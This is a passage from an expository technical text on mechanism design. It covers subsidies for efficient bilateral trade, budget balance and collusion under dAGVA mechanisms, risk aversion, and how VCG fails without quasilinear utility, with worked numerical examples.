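A fixed sum does work if the buyer and seller sign the contract before they learn their own types. At that point the buyer expects to lose 1.75 and the seller expects to gain 3.5, so any payment between those amounts from the seller to the buyer makes both willing to sign. D'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, give pollution agreements, joint research ventures and contracts between firms and their suppliers as examples where people may sign first and learn their private information later.

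### Why efficient trade needs a subsidy

Other payments can't solve the buyer and seller's problem once they know their types. Suppose a mechanism always trades efficiently, makes honesty best on average and leaves no type expecting a loss. A buyer with value 6 could report 2, get the item half the time, and pay what a buyer with value 2 would pay. Their expected gain would be that buyer's, which is at least 0, plus 4 in half the cases, so honesty must give them an expected gain of at least 2. By the same argument, a seller with cost 1 must also expect to gain at least 2, because they could report a cost of 5, sell half the time, and gain 4 more on each sale than a seller with that cost would.

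The buyer and the seller are each the better-off type half the time, so each must expect a payoff of at least 1 before learning their type, for a total of at least 2. Efficient trade creates gains of 1, 5, 1 and 0 in the four equally likely cases, an average of only 1.75. An outsider must therefore supply at least 0.25 on average.

That amount is also enough. Suppose the buyer pays the seller 2 when the reports are (2, 1) and 5 when they are (6, 5), and pays nothing when there is no trade. When the reports are (6, 1), the buyer pays 3, a sponsor adds 1, and the seller receives 4. Honesty is at least as good as lying for every type, and nobody ever loses by taking part. The sponsor pays in one case out of four.

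Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this conflict is general. Suppose that

- the seller's and the buyer's values for an object are independent;
- each value has a positive probability density everywhere on some interval;
- the interiors of the two intervals overlap, so that trade may or may not be worthwhile.

Then no mechanism without an outside subsidy is Bayesian truthful, trades exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and gives every type of buyer and seller a non-negative expected gain.

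The proof adds up the same kind of imitation gains over the whole interval. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the cumulative distributions of the seller's and buyer's values, $a_2$ is the buyer's lowest possible value and $b_1$ the seller's highest, the smallest subsidy is

$$\int_{a_2}^{b_1} \big(1 - F_2(t)\big) F_1(t)\, dt.$$

When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the sponsor would have to put in 1/6 on average, which equals the expected gain from efficient trade.

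The theorem doesn't cover cases with only a few possible values, so the example above needs its own calculation. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case where efficient trade is possible. The seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and they trade at a price of 2 if both agree. No fixed price works when the buyer's value is 2 or 6 and the seller's cost is 1 or 5, because trade at (2, 1) needs a price of at most 2 and trade at (6, 5) needs a price of at least 5.

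Without a subsidy, traders can still get much of the gain. In a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. With uniform values, a seller with value $v$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and a buyer with value $v$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$, so they trade only when the buyer values the object at least 1/4 more than the seller does. Their expected gain is 9/64, about 84% of the efficient amount. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary bargaining game without a subsidy does better in this case.

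All of this depends on quasilinear utility. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops that assumption and finds that efficient trade is generically possible if people's utility doesn't respond too strongly to their private information.

### What the designer has to know

The mechanism works only if participants believe the same odds that the designer uses to calculate the credits, and even a small mismatch can matter. In the buyer–seller example, the designer assumes a 50% chance that the seller's cost is 1. A buyer with value 6 does better to report 2 if they think that chance is above 7/12, or about 58%. If they know the cost is 1, they gain 1.5 by reporting 2 and lose 1 by reporting truthfully.

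D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's theorem for their formula also requires independence, meaning that a person's beliefs about the others are the same whatever their own type. They call this very restrictive, because it implies that everybody's beliefs are common knowledge. Independence fails, for example, if someone who wants a park takes that as a sign that their neighbours want one too.

They therefore proved a second theorem for finitely many types. It replaces independence with a weaker *compatibility condition* on beliefs, and guarantees that some efficient, balanced and Bayesian truthful mechanism exists. Roughly, the condition rules out cases where each person has a lie that would distort the pattern of reports in the same way. In those cases the designer couldn't tell from the reports who had lied, and couldn't fine everybody at once while keeping the budget balanced.

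When two people have related types, either of them can ignore their true type and report one at random, using the odds with which each type normally occurs. The two reports are then unrelated, and nobody can tell which person caused it. *Bayesian incentive compatible beliefs* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1982) uses this to prove that, for two people whose beliefs come from a common prior, the condition is equivalent to their types being independent. It also gives an example of two people with related types for whom an efficient balanced mechanism exists, so the condition isn't necessary for such a mechanism.

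D'Aspremont and colleagues restated the requirement in a form that is easier to interpret. However the total payment varies with the reports, the designer must be able to collect exactly that total without giving anyone a reason to lie. They proved that the designer can balance the budget of every Bayesian truthful mechanism if and only if this condition holds. With three or more people and finitely many types, the condition holds for nearly all possible beliefs.

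A group can balance its budget and keep reports truthful if just one person's beliefs about the others' types don't depend on their own type. Suppose Ann is that person and the group uses a VCG mechanism that leaves a surplus. Ann takes the whole surplus and pays the others its expected value given her report. Her expected gain from this is zero whatever she reports, so it doesn't affect her incentives. The others split a payment that depends only on Ann's report, so it doesn't affect their incentives either.

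If everybody's beliefs about the others depend on their own type, the designer may be able to make people bet on each other's reports. Each person will choose the bet that matches the reports they expect, which reveals their type. Under a stronger condition on beliefs, large enough bets can make any decision rule, even an inefficient one, Bayesian truthful with a balanced budget. The designer must know precisely how each person's beliefs vary with their type.

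Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, calls it "highly implausible" that a designer would have such information. He also notes that independence makes many large decisions nearly trivial. If people's values for a bridge are independent draws from known odds, the average value in a big town will almost certainly be close to its expected value, so the town can decide without asking anyone. Asking is useful when an unknown common factor, such as the state of the local economy, affects everybody's value.

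Hellwig extended the dAGVA mechanism to this case by averaging the payments over the possible states of the common factor, and the budget still balances. He also showed that with more than two people, no efficient mechanism that treats everyone alike can balance the budget if honesty must remain best for every set of odds under which people's values are independent draws from the same distribution. As the group grows, the surplus from the pivot payments becomes almost certain to be close to zero, which strengthens Green and Laffont's earlier result about its expected value. In a small group, though, the dAGVA mechanism's balanced budget depends on information the designer may not have.

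### Collusion

The proof of Bayesian truthfulness assumes that the others are honest, and it doesn't rule out deals between participants. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives an example with three people deciding on a project that each values at −6 or 10 with equal probability. The project goes ahead if at least two of them want it. Under dAGVA, if all three report honestly and only one wants the project, that person receives 2 and the others pay 1 each. If two want it, they receive 1 each and the third pays 2.

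Suppose the first person values the project at −6 and the second at 10, and both agree to report 10. If the third person reports −6, the pair's combined utility rises from 1 to 6, because the project now goes ahead and the third person pays them 2. If the third person reports 10, their utility rises from 3 to 4. The second person can share the gain with the first, so both benefit.

Csóka and several co-authors proposed a different balanced mechanism, which processes the reports one at a time and makes payments between each pair of people as it goes. Before anyone reports, each of the three expects 3 from the project. Suppose the reports, in order, are −6, −6 and 10.

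1. The first report lowers what each of the others can expect to 2.5, so the first person pays each of them 0.5.
2. The second report stops the project. The first person, who had expected to lose 1.5, now loses nothing and pays the second person 1.5. The third person had expected 2.5 and now gets nothing, so the second pays them 2.5.
3. The third report changes nothing, so it leads to no payments.

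Overall, the first person pays 2.5, the second pays 0.5 and the third receives 3. Before learning their type, an honest person can expect 3 whatever the others report, while under dAGVA they can expect 1 or 5 depending on the others' reports. No group can increase its expected total by lying together, because every honest person outside the group still expects 3 and the total can't exceed 9. The calculations still require the odds of each type. With only two people, dAGVA already gives this guarantee. In the buyer–seller example, the honest buyer's average over their own two types is −1.75 whether the seller reports 1 or 5.

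### Balancing the budget in every case

Some mechanisms balance only on average, so a sponsor has to cover deficits in some cases and collect surpluses in others. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) proves that, when types are independent, a designer can convert a voluntary, Bayesian truthful mechanism that doesn't lose money on average into one that balances exactly for every set of reports. Outcomes stay the same, as do expected payments after the designer returns any average surplus, so each type still has the same reasons to be honest and take part.

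In the buyer–seller example, the sponsor could use this to pay the seller a flat 0.25 instead of paying 1 in one case out of four. The buyer would then pay the seller 1.25 at (2, 1), 4.25 at (6, 1), 3.75 at (6, 5) and 0.75 at (2, 5). Each type's expected gain is the same as under the sponsor's earlier scheme. But at (2, 5) the buyer now pays 0.75 without getting the item, and at (6, 5) the seller gives up an item that costs them 5 and receives only 4, including the sponsor's 0.25. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* notes that under the converted payments, taking part is still worthwhile on average but may not be in hindsight.

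*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) shows how to avoid the drawback when the average is over a mechanism's random draws. It studies mechanisms for one buyer and one seller in which honesty is best on average over those draws. If taking part is worthwhile and the budget balances on average over the draws, the designer can make both hold in every draw without changing when the two trade or what they expect to pay.

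Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, balances VCG payments without using the odds of people's types. The designer publishes several payment rules in advance. After people have reported, an outside event that nobody controls determines which rule applies, and nobody knows how likely each rule is. Suppose three people bid 9, 6 and 1 for an object in a second-price auction, where the winner normally pays 6 to the auctioneer. The designer announces two rules:

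- under rule A, the first bidder pays their normal price, and the other two pay theirs minus half of the auction's total revenue each;
- under rule B, the first bidder pays their normal price minus the total revenue, and the other two pay their normal prices.

With these bids, the first bidder pays 6 and the others receive 3 each under rule A, while nobody pays anything under rule B. Payments sum to zero under both rules. If bidders judge the auction by their worst possible outcome, the first bidder expects to pay 6 and the others expect to pay nothing, as in the ordinary auction. Honest bidding is therefore still a dominant strategy for these bidders.

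The method fails for bidders who assign probabilities to the rules. If the second bidder raises their bid from 6 to 8, they still lose the auction, but rule A now gives them 4 instead of 3, and rule B still costs them nothing. So anyone who thinks rule A has some chance of applying gains by exaggerating. Bidders could learn the odds if the auction were repeated. If everyone knows the exact odds, the method can preserve only payments that already balance, because average payments under balanced rules add up to zero.

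Partial knowledge makes the payments larger. In a version of the auction with three rules, each with at least a 27% chance of applying, one rule charges the winner 14 for an object they value at 9. Odahara therefore considers Cavallo's rebates more reliable when an organiser may keep some of the money. With these bids, the rebates would return only 2.67 of the 6, but they don't depend on how people deal with uncertainty.

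Odahara's main method, in which each person's most expensive rule is fixed in advance, can redistribute an auctioneer's revenue. It can't repair payments that run a deficit, so it can't replace the sponsor in the buyer–seller example.

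## What quasilinear utility assumes

The VCG and dAGVA proofs assume quasilinear utility. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* (2020) describes this assumption as central to research on mechanisms with payments. Conitzer and Sandholm call it "quite unrealistic". They object that people with quasilinear utility are risk-neutral, don't care what happens to their friends or enemies, and value money independently of everything else about the outcome. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who adopt the assumption, say it amounts to allowing unrestricted side payments.

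The two descriptions differ because the formula $u_i = v_i(\text{outcome}) + m_i$ combines several assumptions. Any of them can fail while the others hold:

- The rules let participants pay and receive money. A law against paying voters breaks this part even if every voter's preferences fit the formula.
- A dollar is worth the same whatever the outcome and however much money a person has. Suppose Dan is choosing between a holiday in a city and one in a remote cabin. The cabin gives him 60 units of enjoyment plus 1 for each dollar in his pocket, and the city gives him 2 for each dollar. With $100 he would pay up to $20 extra for the city, and with $160 he would pay up to $50.
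- People judge an uncertain result by its average. Eve breaks only this part if she trades outcomes against money as the formula describes, but prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.
- People care about their own payments and nobody else's. Cat breaks this part if she would rather pay $20 when Ann also pays $20 than pay $19 when Ann pays nothing.
- Everyone can afford any payment. Someone who values the park at $50 but has only $30, and can't borrow, breaks this part.

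Conitzer and Sandholm object to what quasilinear utility assumes about the value of a dollar, attitudes to risk and concern for other people. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's remark is about which payments the rules allow and which payments people can afford.

### Permission to pay and the worth of money

Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, distinguish side payments, which belong to the rules of a game, from preferences that are linear in money. Neither implies the other. In one of their examples, three people with quasilinear preferences choose between two options by majority vote. Two of them gain 10 each from the first option, and the third gains 15 from the second. If the rules forbid payments, the only possible results are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). If the rules allow them, the first two can each give 5 to the third, which results in (5, 5, 10).

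The link that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet draw between the formula and side payments holds in one sense. Aumann (1960), in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities*, proved that with at least three people, utility is freely transferable between them only if everyone's utility is linear in money. With two people, it can be freely transferable without being linear. Suppose each person's utility is the cube of the money they receive. If one pays the other $2, their utilities are −8 and 8, and for any payment, one person's gain in utility equals the other's loss. If the payer instead splits the $2 equally between two people, the three utilities are −8, 1 and 1, which sum to −6.

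Linear utility also gives meaning to the total value that VCG and dAGVA maximise. If the choice moved from the park to the library, Ann would lose 20, Cat would lose 10 and Ben would gain 40. Ben could pay Ann 25 and Cat 12, and all three would be better off. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, note that such payments exist whenever a group chooses an outcome without the highest total. Kaneko and Wooders stress that this doesn't require comparing one person's happiness with another's. But Cat receives no payment under VCG. If she is poor and a dollar matters more to her than to Ben, the dollar total may be a bad measure of how well off the residents are. She still has the same reason to report honestly, because in her report she compares outcomes only with her own money.

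The assumption is more realistic when payments are small relative to people's incomes. Kaneko and Wooders defend it as an approximation in that case, because people can afford to pay and how much money they have left hardly affects what they want. Shoham and Leyton-Brown defend risk neutrality in the same way, for moderate sums. This defence fits a $15 charge for a library much better than the purchase of a house.

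VCG and dAGVA both require that people be able to pay, and their proofs assume that a dollar is worth the same to a given person in every outcome. The two mechanisms differ in how they handle risk and people's concern for others.

### Friends and enemies

Conitzer and Sandholm's point about friends and enemies is too broad, because the value $v_i$ applies to the whole outcome, including what other people get. Suppose Ben and Cat both want a free garden plot, worth 40 to Ben and 45 to Cat, and it is worth 10 to Ann for her friend Ben to get it. In a VCG mechanism, Ann reports her value for each outcome, so her 10 counts. Ben gets the plot, with a total of 50 against 45. Ann pays 5, the loss she imposes on the other two, and Ben pays 35. Each person does best by reporting truthfully. An ordinary second-price auction would give the plot to Cat, because Ann can't express her value for Ben winning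 by bidding for herself.

Quasilinear utility excludes concern for what others pay. If Ann reports 11 instead of 10, she still pays 5, but Ben's payment falls to 34. If she is glad when Ben saves money, she will exaggerate her value, and if she resents him, she might understate it to make him pay more.

In a two-person dAGVA mechanism, concern for the other person's payoff gives neither person a reason to change their report, as long as both judge results by their averages. Each person pays the benefit they can expect from the other's report, so their expected gain is the same whatever the other reports. *Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design* studies budget-balanced mechanisms with this property.

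The formula also excludes concern for another person's private satisfaction. Suppose Ann's pleasure equals a quarter of whatever the plot is worth to Ben. Then she should report 10 only if his value is 40, which she may not know. The mechanism could ask her for the fraction and apply it to Ben's report, but honesty would no longer be a dominant strategy, because her honest answer would be sure to serve her best only if Ben were honest too. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (2026) studies bidders whose payoffs include a fraction of the winner's value for the object, and who may be unable to observe that value.

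### Risk under VCG

In a deterministic VCG mechanism, an honest report maximizes a participant's value minus payment, whatever the others report. If the participant's utility is $f(w)$, where $w$ is this net amount and $f$ is any increasing function, honesty is still best because a larger $w$ gives a larger $f(w)$. Ann's net gains are 5 from the park, 15 from the library and 0 from the car park, so she prefers the library however cautious or reckless she is. Her uncertainty about Ben's and Cat's reports doesn't matter, because honesty is best whatever they report. The designer doesn't need to know $f$.

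Deterministic VCG mechanisms need only *parallel preferences*, meaning that how much more a person would pay for one outcome than another doesn't depend on what they are already charged. Conitzer and Sandholm's complaint about risk neutrality therefore doesn't apply to these mechanisms.

This argument assumes a particular kind of risk aversion. Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, model utility as $f(v - p)$, where $p$ is the payment and $f$ bends downwards. Shoham and Leyton-Brown instead apply a function to the payment alone, so that utility is $v - f(p)$. Suppose the park gives Ann 20 more units of utility than the library, and paying $p$ dollars lowers her utility by $p^2/20$. If the library is free, she would pay $20 for the park. If the library costs $48, she would pay only $4 more for the park, because $52^2/20$ exceeds $48^2/20$ by 20. The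 extra amount she would pay depends on the library's price, so her preferences are not parallel and the VCG proof fails.

Which model fits depends on what the value consists of. A company values a contract for its profit, which offsets a payment dollar for dollar, but Ann's enjoyment of a park doesn't help her pay her rent. Baisa and Burkett (2019), in *Efficient ex post implementable auctions and English auctions*, allow for both kinds of value by dropping quasilinearity and assuming only positive wealth effects, meaning that a bidder would pay more if she were richer. Theorems for preferences that aren't parallel, such as the dictatorship result of Ma, Meir and Parkes, leave designers with far fewer truthful mechanisms.

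Risk aversion also changes bids when the outcome itself has an uncertain value. Take a quite cautious bidder with utility $1 - e^{-5w}$ and an object that will be worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. The object is worth 0.5 on average, but this bidder would pay at most about 0.14. Their best bid in a second-price auction is that amount, which honestly reports what they would pay. But the object may then go to a less risk-averse bidder who values it less on average. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, prove that more risk-averse bidders bid less in a broad class of second-price auctions with such uncertainty.

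Some VCG mechanisms choose outcomes at random because finding the best outcome exactly can take too much computation. Honesty then maximises a participant's average gain but not necessarily their gain in every case, so a risk-averse participant may prefer to report falsely.

A cautious person may also refuse to join a mechanism even if they would report honestly in it. Cavallo designed efficient, dominant-strategy truthful mechanisms that meet the budget and participation constraints on average, before people learn their types. Participants may still take a loss, so whether they join depends on their attitude to risk.

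### Risk under dAGVA

Under dAGVA, honesty is best only on average. Suppose two bidders want the same object, and each one's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. If a bidder reports $r$, the other bidder, with value $u$, gets the object when $u > r$ and can expect a value of $(1 - r^2)/2$. This is the first bidder's credit. The other bidder's credit is $(1 - u^2)/2$ by the same calculation, so the first bidder receives

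$$\frac{1 - r^2}{2} - \frac{1 - u^2}{2} = \frac{u^2 - r^2}{2}.$$

The winner always pays the loser. With reports of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, the payment is 0.08. A risk-neutral bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ expects to gain $vr - r^2/2 + 1/6$, which is highest when $r = v$.

Now suppose that a bidder with value 0.5 has the cautious utility $1 - e^{-5w}$, and that the other bidder is honest. Raising the report slightly above 0.5 has two effects:

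- The bidder wins in a few more cases, where the other's value is just above 0.5. Almost no money changes hands in these cases, so the bidder's net gain goes from about 0 to about 0.5. Their utility rises by $1 - e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.92, for each unit of extra probability.
- The bidder receives less, or pays more, in every case. For each unit by which the report rises, the loss is 0.5 in money. An extra unit of money is worth about 1.56 to this bidder on average, so the loss in utility is about 0.78.

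The gain from overstating exceeds the loss, so the risk-averse bidder overstates. For a risk-neutral bidder, the gain and loss would both equal 0.5 and cancel out. The risk-averse bidder's best report is about 0.60, so the mechanism gives them the object over an honest rival who values it more, at 0.55. dAGVA is therefore not even Bayesian truthful when bidders are risk averse.

A bidder who narrowly loses when everyone reports honestly gets almost nothing, and reporting a higher value protects against this. Pease and Whitmeyer describe the same motive in first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid. If bidders know what the object is worth to them, bidding higher gives up some profit for a better chance of winning, so risk-averse bidders bid more. *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (2013) notes that first-price auctions therefore tend to raise more revenue than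 second-price ones.

### Insuring the participants

Dughmi and Peres show how a designer can remove the risk from an honest report without changing the outcomes. If the original mechanism chooses outcome $x$ and charges $p$, the new one charges

$$p' = v(x) - \mathbb{E}[v(x) - p],$$

where $v$ is the reported value. An honest participant gets their expected gain for certain. A false report can't raise the average gain and may bring risk back, so a risk-averse person has no reason to lie. The designer doesn't need to know how cautious anyone is. Dughmi and Peres prove this for dominant strategies and extend it to Bayesian mechanisms.

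In the example, an honest bidder with value $v$ expects a payoff of $v^2/2 + 1/6$, which is about 0.29 when $v$ is 0.5. Under the insured payments, this bidder receives 0.29 after losing and pays 0.21 after winning. But a sponsor has to provide the insurance. If both bidders report 1, the sponsor pays out a total of 1/3, and if one reports 1 and the other 0, the sponsor collects 1/6. The payments balance only on average, so the designer loses the exact budget balance that was the reason for using dAGVA.

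One of the bidders can take the sponsor's place. *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation* (Safronov, 2018) presents a mechanism like the one Csóka describes, which processes the reports one at a time. Suppose it processes the cautious bidder's report of 0.5 first.

1. The other bidder, who could expect 1/3 from the object, can now expect 3/8, and pays the cautious bidder the difference of 1/24.
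2. The cautious bidder can now expect 0.25 from the object, an even chance of winning something worth 0.5. If the other bidder reports more than 0.5 and takes the object, they pay the cautious bidder 0.25. If they report less, the cautious bidder gets the object and pays them 0.25.

The cautious bidder ends up with about 0.29 either way, as under the sponsor's insurance. The other bidder pays 0.29 to take the object or receives 0.21 for leaving it. The difference is 0.5, the same price as in a second-price auction, so honesty is best for them whatever their attitude to risk. The budget balances in every case. With more people, an honest person's result doesn't depend on any report processed after theirs. The same argument then shows that honesty remains best for risk-averse participants who believe the odds the mechanism uses. This result covers only risk aversion of the form $f(v - p)$.

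Safronov argues that the mechanism's guarantee, which holds on average over a person's own possible types, should attract people who dislike risk or find it hard to predict what others will do. Csóka adds that averaging the payments over every order of processing gives the smallest total variance of utilities among all mechanisms with such a guarantee. In his example, three people each value a project at −6 or 10, and the variance of each person's utility is 32.5 under this version and 42.5 under dAGVA.

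Insurance keeps people's reports truthful, but maximising the sum of values may still be the wrong goal. Dughmi and Peres concede that this goal already presumes risk neutrality. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2021) gives the example of a public decision that affects only one person and would expose them to a huge risk. An efficient mechanism considers only the expected gain, even if that person is very risk averse.

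Risk aversion can also make an efficient agreement easier to reach. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that a buyer and a seller can trade efficiently without a subsidy if their risk aversion or wealth effects are large enough.

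## Wealth effects and budget limits

VCG can fail when a dollar is worth more to a person under one outcome than under another. Suppose Ann pays $z$ dollars, and her utility is $50 - 2z$ for the park, $30 - z$ for the library and $-z$ for the car park. A dollar is worth twice as much to her if the street gets a park, perhaps because she would want to spend money at its café and boat hire. How much more she would pay for the park than for the library then depends on the library's price. She would pay 10 more if the library were free, 5 more if it cost 10, and nothing more if it cost 20.

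The mechanism requires one number from Ann for each outcome, so the designer has to decide what to ask her. Suppose the designer asks for the most she would pay for each outcome if she could otherwise have the car park for free. Her honest answers are 25 for the park, 30 for the library and 0 for the car park. If Ben's and Cat's reports add up to 32, 30 and 20 respectively, the library wins by 60 to 57 and Ann pays 2, which gives her a utility of 28. If she had reported 0 for the library, the park would have won, and she would have paid nothing because it is Ben and Cat's joint favourite, giving her a utility of 50.

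The designer could instead ask what each outcome is worth to Ann if she pays nothing. She answers 50, 30 and 0. If Ben's and Cat's reports now add up to 20, 38 and 10, the park wins by 70 to 68 and Ann pays 18, which leaves her with a utility of 14. The library would have cost her nothing and given her 30, so she would have done better by understating her value for the park.

### Which preferences VCG can handle

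Ma, Meir and Parkes worked out where the boundary lies in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*. Write $u_a(z)$ for a person's utility from outcome $a$ at price $z$, and $p_a$ for the most they would pay for $a$ if they could otherwise have their worst outcome for free. Their preferences are parallel if, for any two outcomes where $a$ is at least as good as $b$ when both are free,

$$u_a\big(z + (p_a - p_b)\big) = u_b(z) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } p_b.$$

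If a person has parallel preferences, their curves of utility against price for different outcomes are sideways shifts of one another. The value of a dollar to them can depend on their level of utility, but not on which outcome produced it. For example, a resident has parallel preferences if each dollar they pay lowers their utility by 3 units, whatever the street builds.

For parallel preferences, the designer can run VCG on the amounts $p_a$ instead of values. Ma and colleagues prove that this generalised mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful, never pays anyone, and never leaves an honest participant worse off than if they got their worst outcome for free. They also extend Roberts' theorem, showing that with three or more outcomes and no restriction on what people might be willing to pay, every deterministic mechanism with these properties maximises a weighted total of the amounts $p_a$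 plus a fixed bonus for each outcome.

### One odd preference and a dictator

Their main theorem concerns what happens when some people might have preferences that aren't parallel. It assumes that a person's utility falls continuously as they pay more, and that a large enough payment makes any outcome worse than the worst one for free. Suppose also that

- there are at least three outcomes, and each of them wins under some set of reports;
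- each participant's possible preferences include parallel ones with every pattern of willingness to pay, as they do if anyone might be quasilinear with any values;
- for all participants except at most one, at least one non-parallel preference is also possible;
- the mechanism is deterministic and dominant-strategy truthful;
- it never pays anyone, and never leaves an honest participant worse off than with their worst outcome for free.

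Then the mechanism is a *fixed-price dictatorship*. One person faces a preset price for each outcome and picks the outcome they like best at those prices. Nobody else has any influence, and nobody else pays unless the dictator is tied between several favourites.

A case with two people, Ann and Ben, shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the mechanism counts their reports equally when both have parallel preferences. Ann's prices can depend only on Ben's report, so she faces ordinary VCG prices even when her preferences are the unusual ones described above. Ben's prices can depend only on Ann's report, and the designer can choose them freely. The outcome must be the best one for each of them at the prices they face.

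- Suppose Ben values the library at 40, the park at about 30 and the car park at 0. Ann can have the library free, and the park costs her about 10. She prefers the library once the park costs more than 10, which happens when Ben values the library over 10 more than the park. Ben has to switch at the same point, so the library must cost him exactly 10 more than the park.
- Suppose Ben values the car park at 60, the library at 40 and the park at about 40. The library now costs Ann 20, and so, roughly, does the park. She prefers the library once the park costs more than 20, which happens when Ben values the library more than the park. The library and the park must therefore cost Ben the same.

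Ann's report is the same in both cases, so Ben's prices must be the same too, and no prices satisfy both requirements. The designer can avoid this conflict only by ignoring either Ann or Ben. The conflict remains with other weights. If two participants are certain to have parallel preferences, a VCG mechanism that counts only those two is truthful and isn't a dictatorship. The theorem therefore requires that non-parallel preferences be possible for all but one of the group.

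The preset prices disappear if anyone can opt out, paying nothing and accepting what the others choose. A dictator who faced a price for their favourite outcome would opt out whenever the others were going to choose it anyway. Ma and colleagues also prove a version for mechanisms that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome and payments would make somebody better off without making anyone else worse off or reducing the total paid. For these mechanisms, allowing just one participant a single non-parallel preference leaves only dictatorships in which the dictator pays nothing.

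### Small departures from quasilinear utility

The conditions on payments matter when there are only a few odd preferences. If a person's preferences fail to be parallel only at low prices, the designer can charge them a fixed fee high enough that they never face those prices. This keeps the mechanism truthful, but it can leave someone worse off than if they got their worst outcome for free.

The fee doesn't help if the possible preferences are a little more varied. Suppose each person's utility from an outcome is a value minus either $\alpha z$ or $\beta z$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are different positive numbers. The values can be anything, and each outcome can have either slope. Ann's utility has this form, with slopes of 2 and 1. With at least three outcomes, every deterministic, dominant-strategy truthful mechanism that can choose each outcome is then a fixed-price dictatorship, even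 if it may pay people or make them worse off. This holds however close $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, and even when the designer knows them.

The theorem is about exact truthfulness, though, and nearly quasilinear people have little to gain by lying. Suppose Ann's utility for the park were $50 - 1.01z$ and she reported 50 to an ordinary VCG mechanism. Honesty would be best for her if the slope were exactly 1, and her real utility differs from that case by 1% of what she pays. A lie could therefore gain her at most 1% of her payment, or 0.18 at a price of 18, compared with 16 in the earlier example. Even a small wealth effect can trigger the impossibility, but the possible gain from lying under VCG grows gradually with the size of the effect.

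### The escape with two outcomes

With only two outcomes, all preferences that satisfy the theorem's basic assumptions are parallel. Each participant can have the option the others prefer for free, so all that matters is how much they would pay for the other one. Suppose the residents have ruled out the car park. Ann would pay 10 to have the park instead of a free library, and she reports 10. If Ben and Cat together value the library 6 more than the park, Ann gets the park, pays 6 and has a utility of 38. If they value it 30 more, as in the original example, the library wins and she pays nothing. She never has to compare two outcomes that both cost her money, which is what caused the problem with Ben.

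Pivot payments guarantee truthful reports when a town votes on one yes-or-no project, whatever its residents' wealth effects are, but the guarantee no longer holds if the town adds a third option.

### What survives for a single participant

*Mechanism design without quasilinearity* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2020) gives two conditions that a truthful mechanism must satisfy for each person when the others' reports are fixed. First, as with VCG, all types of that person who get the same alternative must pay the same price for it. Second, the mechanism must satisfy a version of weak monotonicity that allows for wealth effects. Suppose one type gets the library at a price of 6 and another type gets the park. The type that gets the park must be willing to pay at least as much for the park, in place of the library at 6, as the type that gets the library. When the set of possible preferences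 is varied enough, these two conditions are also sufficient.

Kazumura and colleagues also prove that, with wealth effects, each decision rule has at most one payment rule that makes it truthful. Under quasilinear utility, a designer can add any lump sum $h_i$ to someone's payment without affecting their choice, but with wealth effects a lump sum can change it. If the park costs Ann 9 and the library is free, she chooses the park, for a utility of 32 instead of 30. If both prices rise by 6, she chooses the library, for 24 instead of 20. Cavallo's rebates rely on lump sums, so they can't return money to people like Ann without changing the decision rule.

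The result holds for sets of preferences arbitrarily close to quasilinear utility. For example, it holds if the set contains every preference that is within some fixed distance of a quasilinear one and under which a richer person would pay more for a better alternative.

A third result helps sellers when everyone agrees on a worst alternative, such as getting nothing, and taking part is voluntary. The designer can then convert any truthful mechanism into another truthful one in which the worst alternative is free and nobody pays less than before. Under quasilinear utility, this only requires adding a constant to the prices. Otherwise, it may also move some people to a more expensive alternative. A seller maximising revenue can therefore focus on deciding which types get which alternative. The price of each alternative is then the lowest amount that any type who gets it would pay.

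These conditions apply to each person separately. The residents had to find one outcome that suited everybody at their own prices. This is easier in auctions, because a buyer usually doesn't care what happens to the items they don't get.

### Selling chances of winning

A second-price auction of a single item stays truthful under any wealth effects, because each bidder only has to compare getting the item at some price with getting nothing and paying nothing. However, the seller may be able to raise more money with a different auction format.

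Most things that people bid large sums for are *normal goods*, meaning that people would pay more for them if they were richer. Companies that buy oil or radio spectrum rights can behave the same way even if they are risk-neutral, because they spend their own cash first and then have to borrow at a higher cost. *Auction design without quasilinear preferences* (Baisa, 2017) gives the example of a bidder with wealth $w$ of 100 whose utility is $\sqrt{w}$, plus 4 if they own the item. They would pay at most 64 for the item, because $4 + \sqrt{36} = \sqrt{100}$. But they would pay up to 80 per unit of probability for a small chance of winning, so they would pay nearly 0.80 for a 1% chance. The rate is higher because losing a little money matters less to someone who has spent little so far, and this outweighs the bidder's dislike of risk.

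Suppose ten such bidders want the item. An ordinary first-price or second-price auction can't raise more than 64. If the seller offers each of them a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning, each would pay up to 7.84, since $0.4 + \sqrt{92.16} = 10$, so the ten tickets can bring in up to 78.40.

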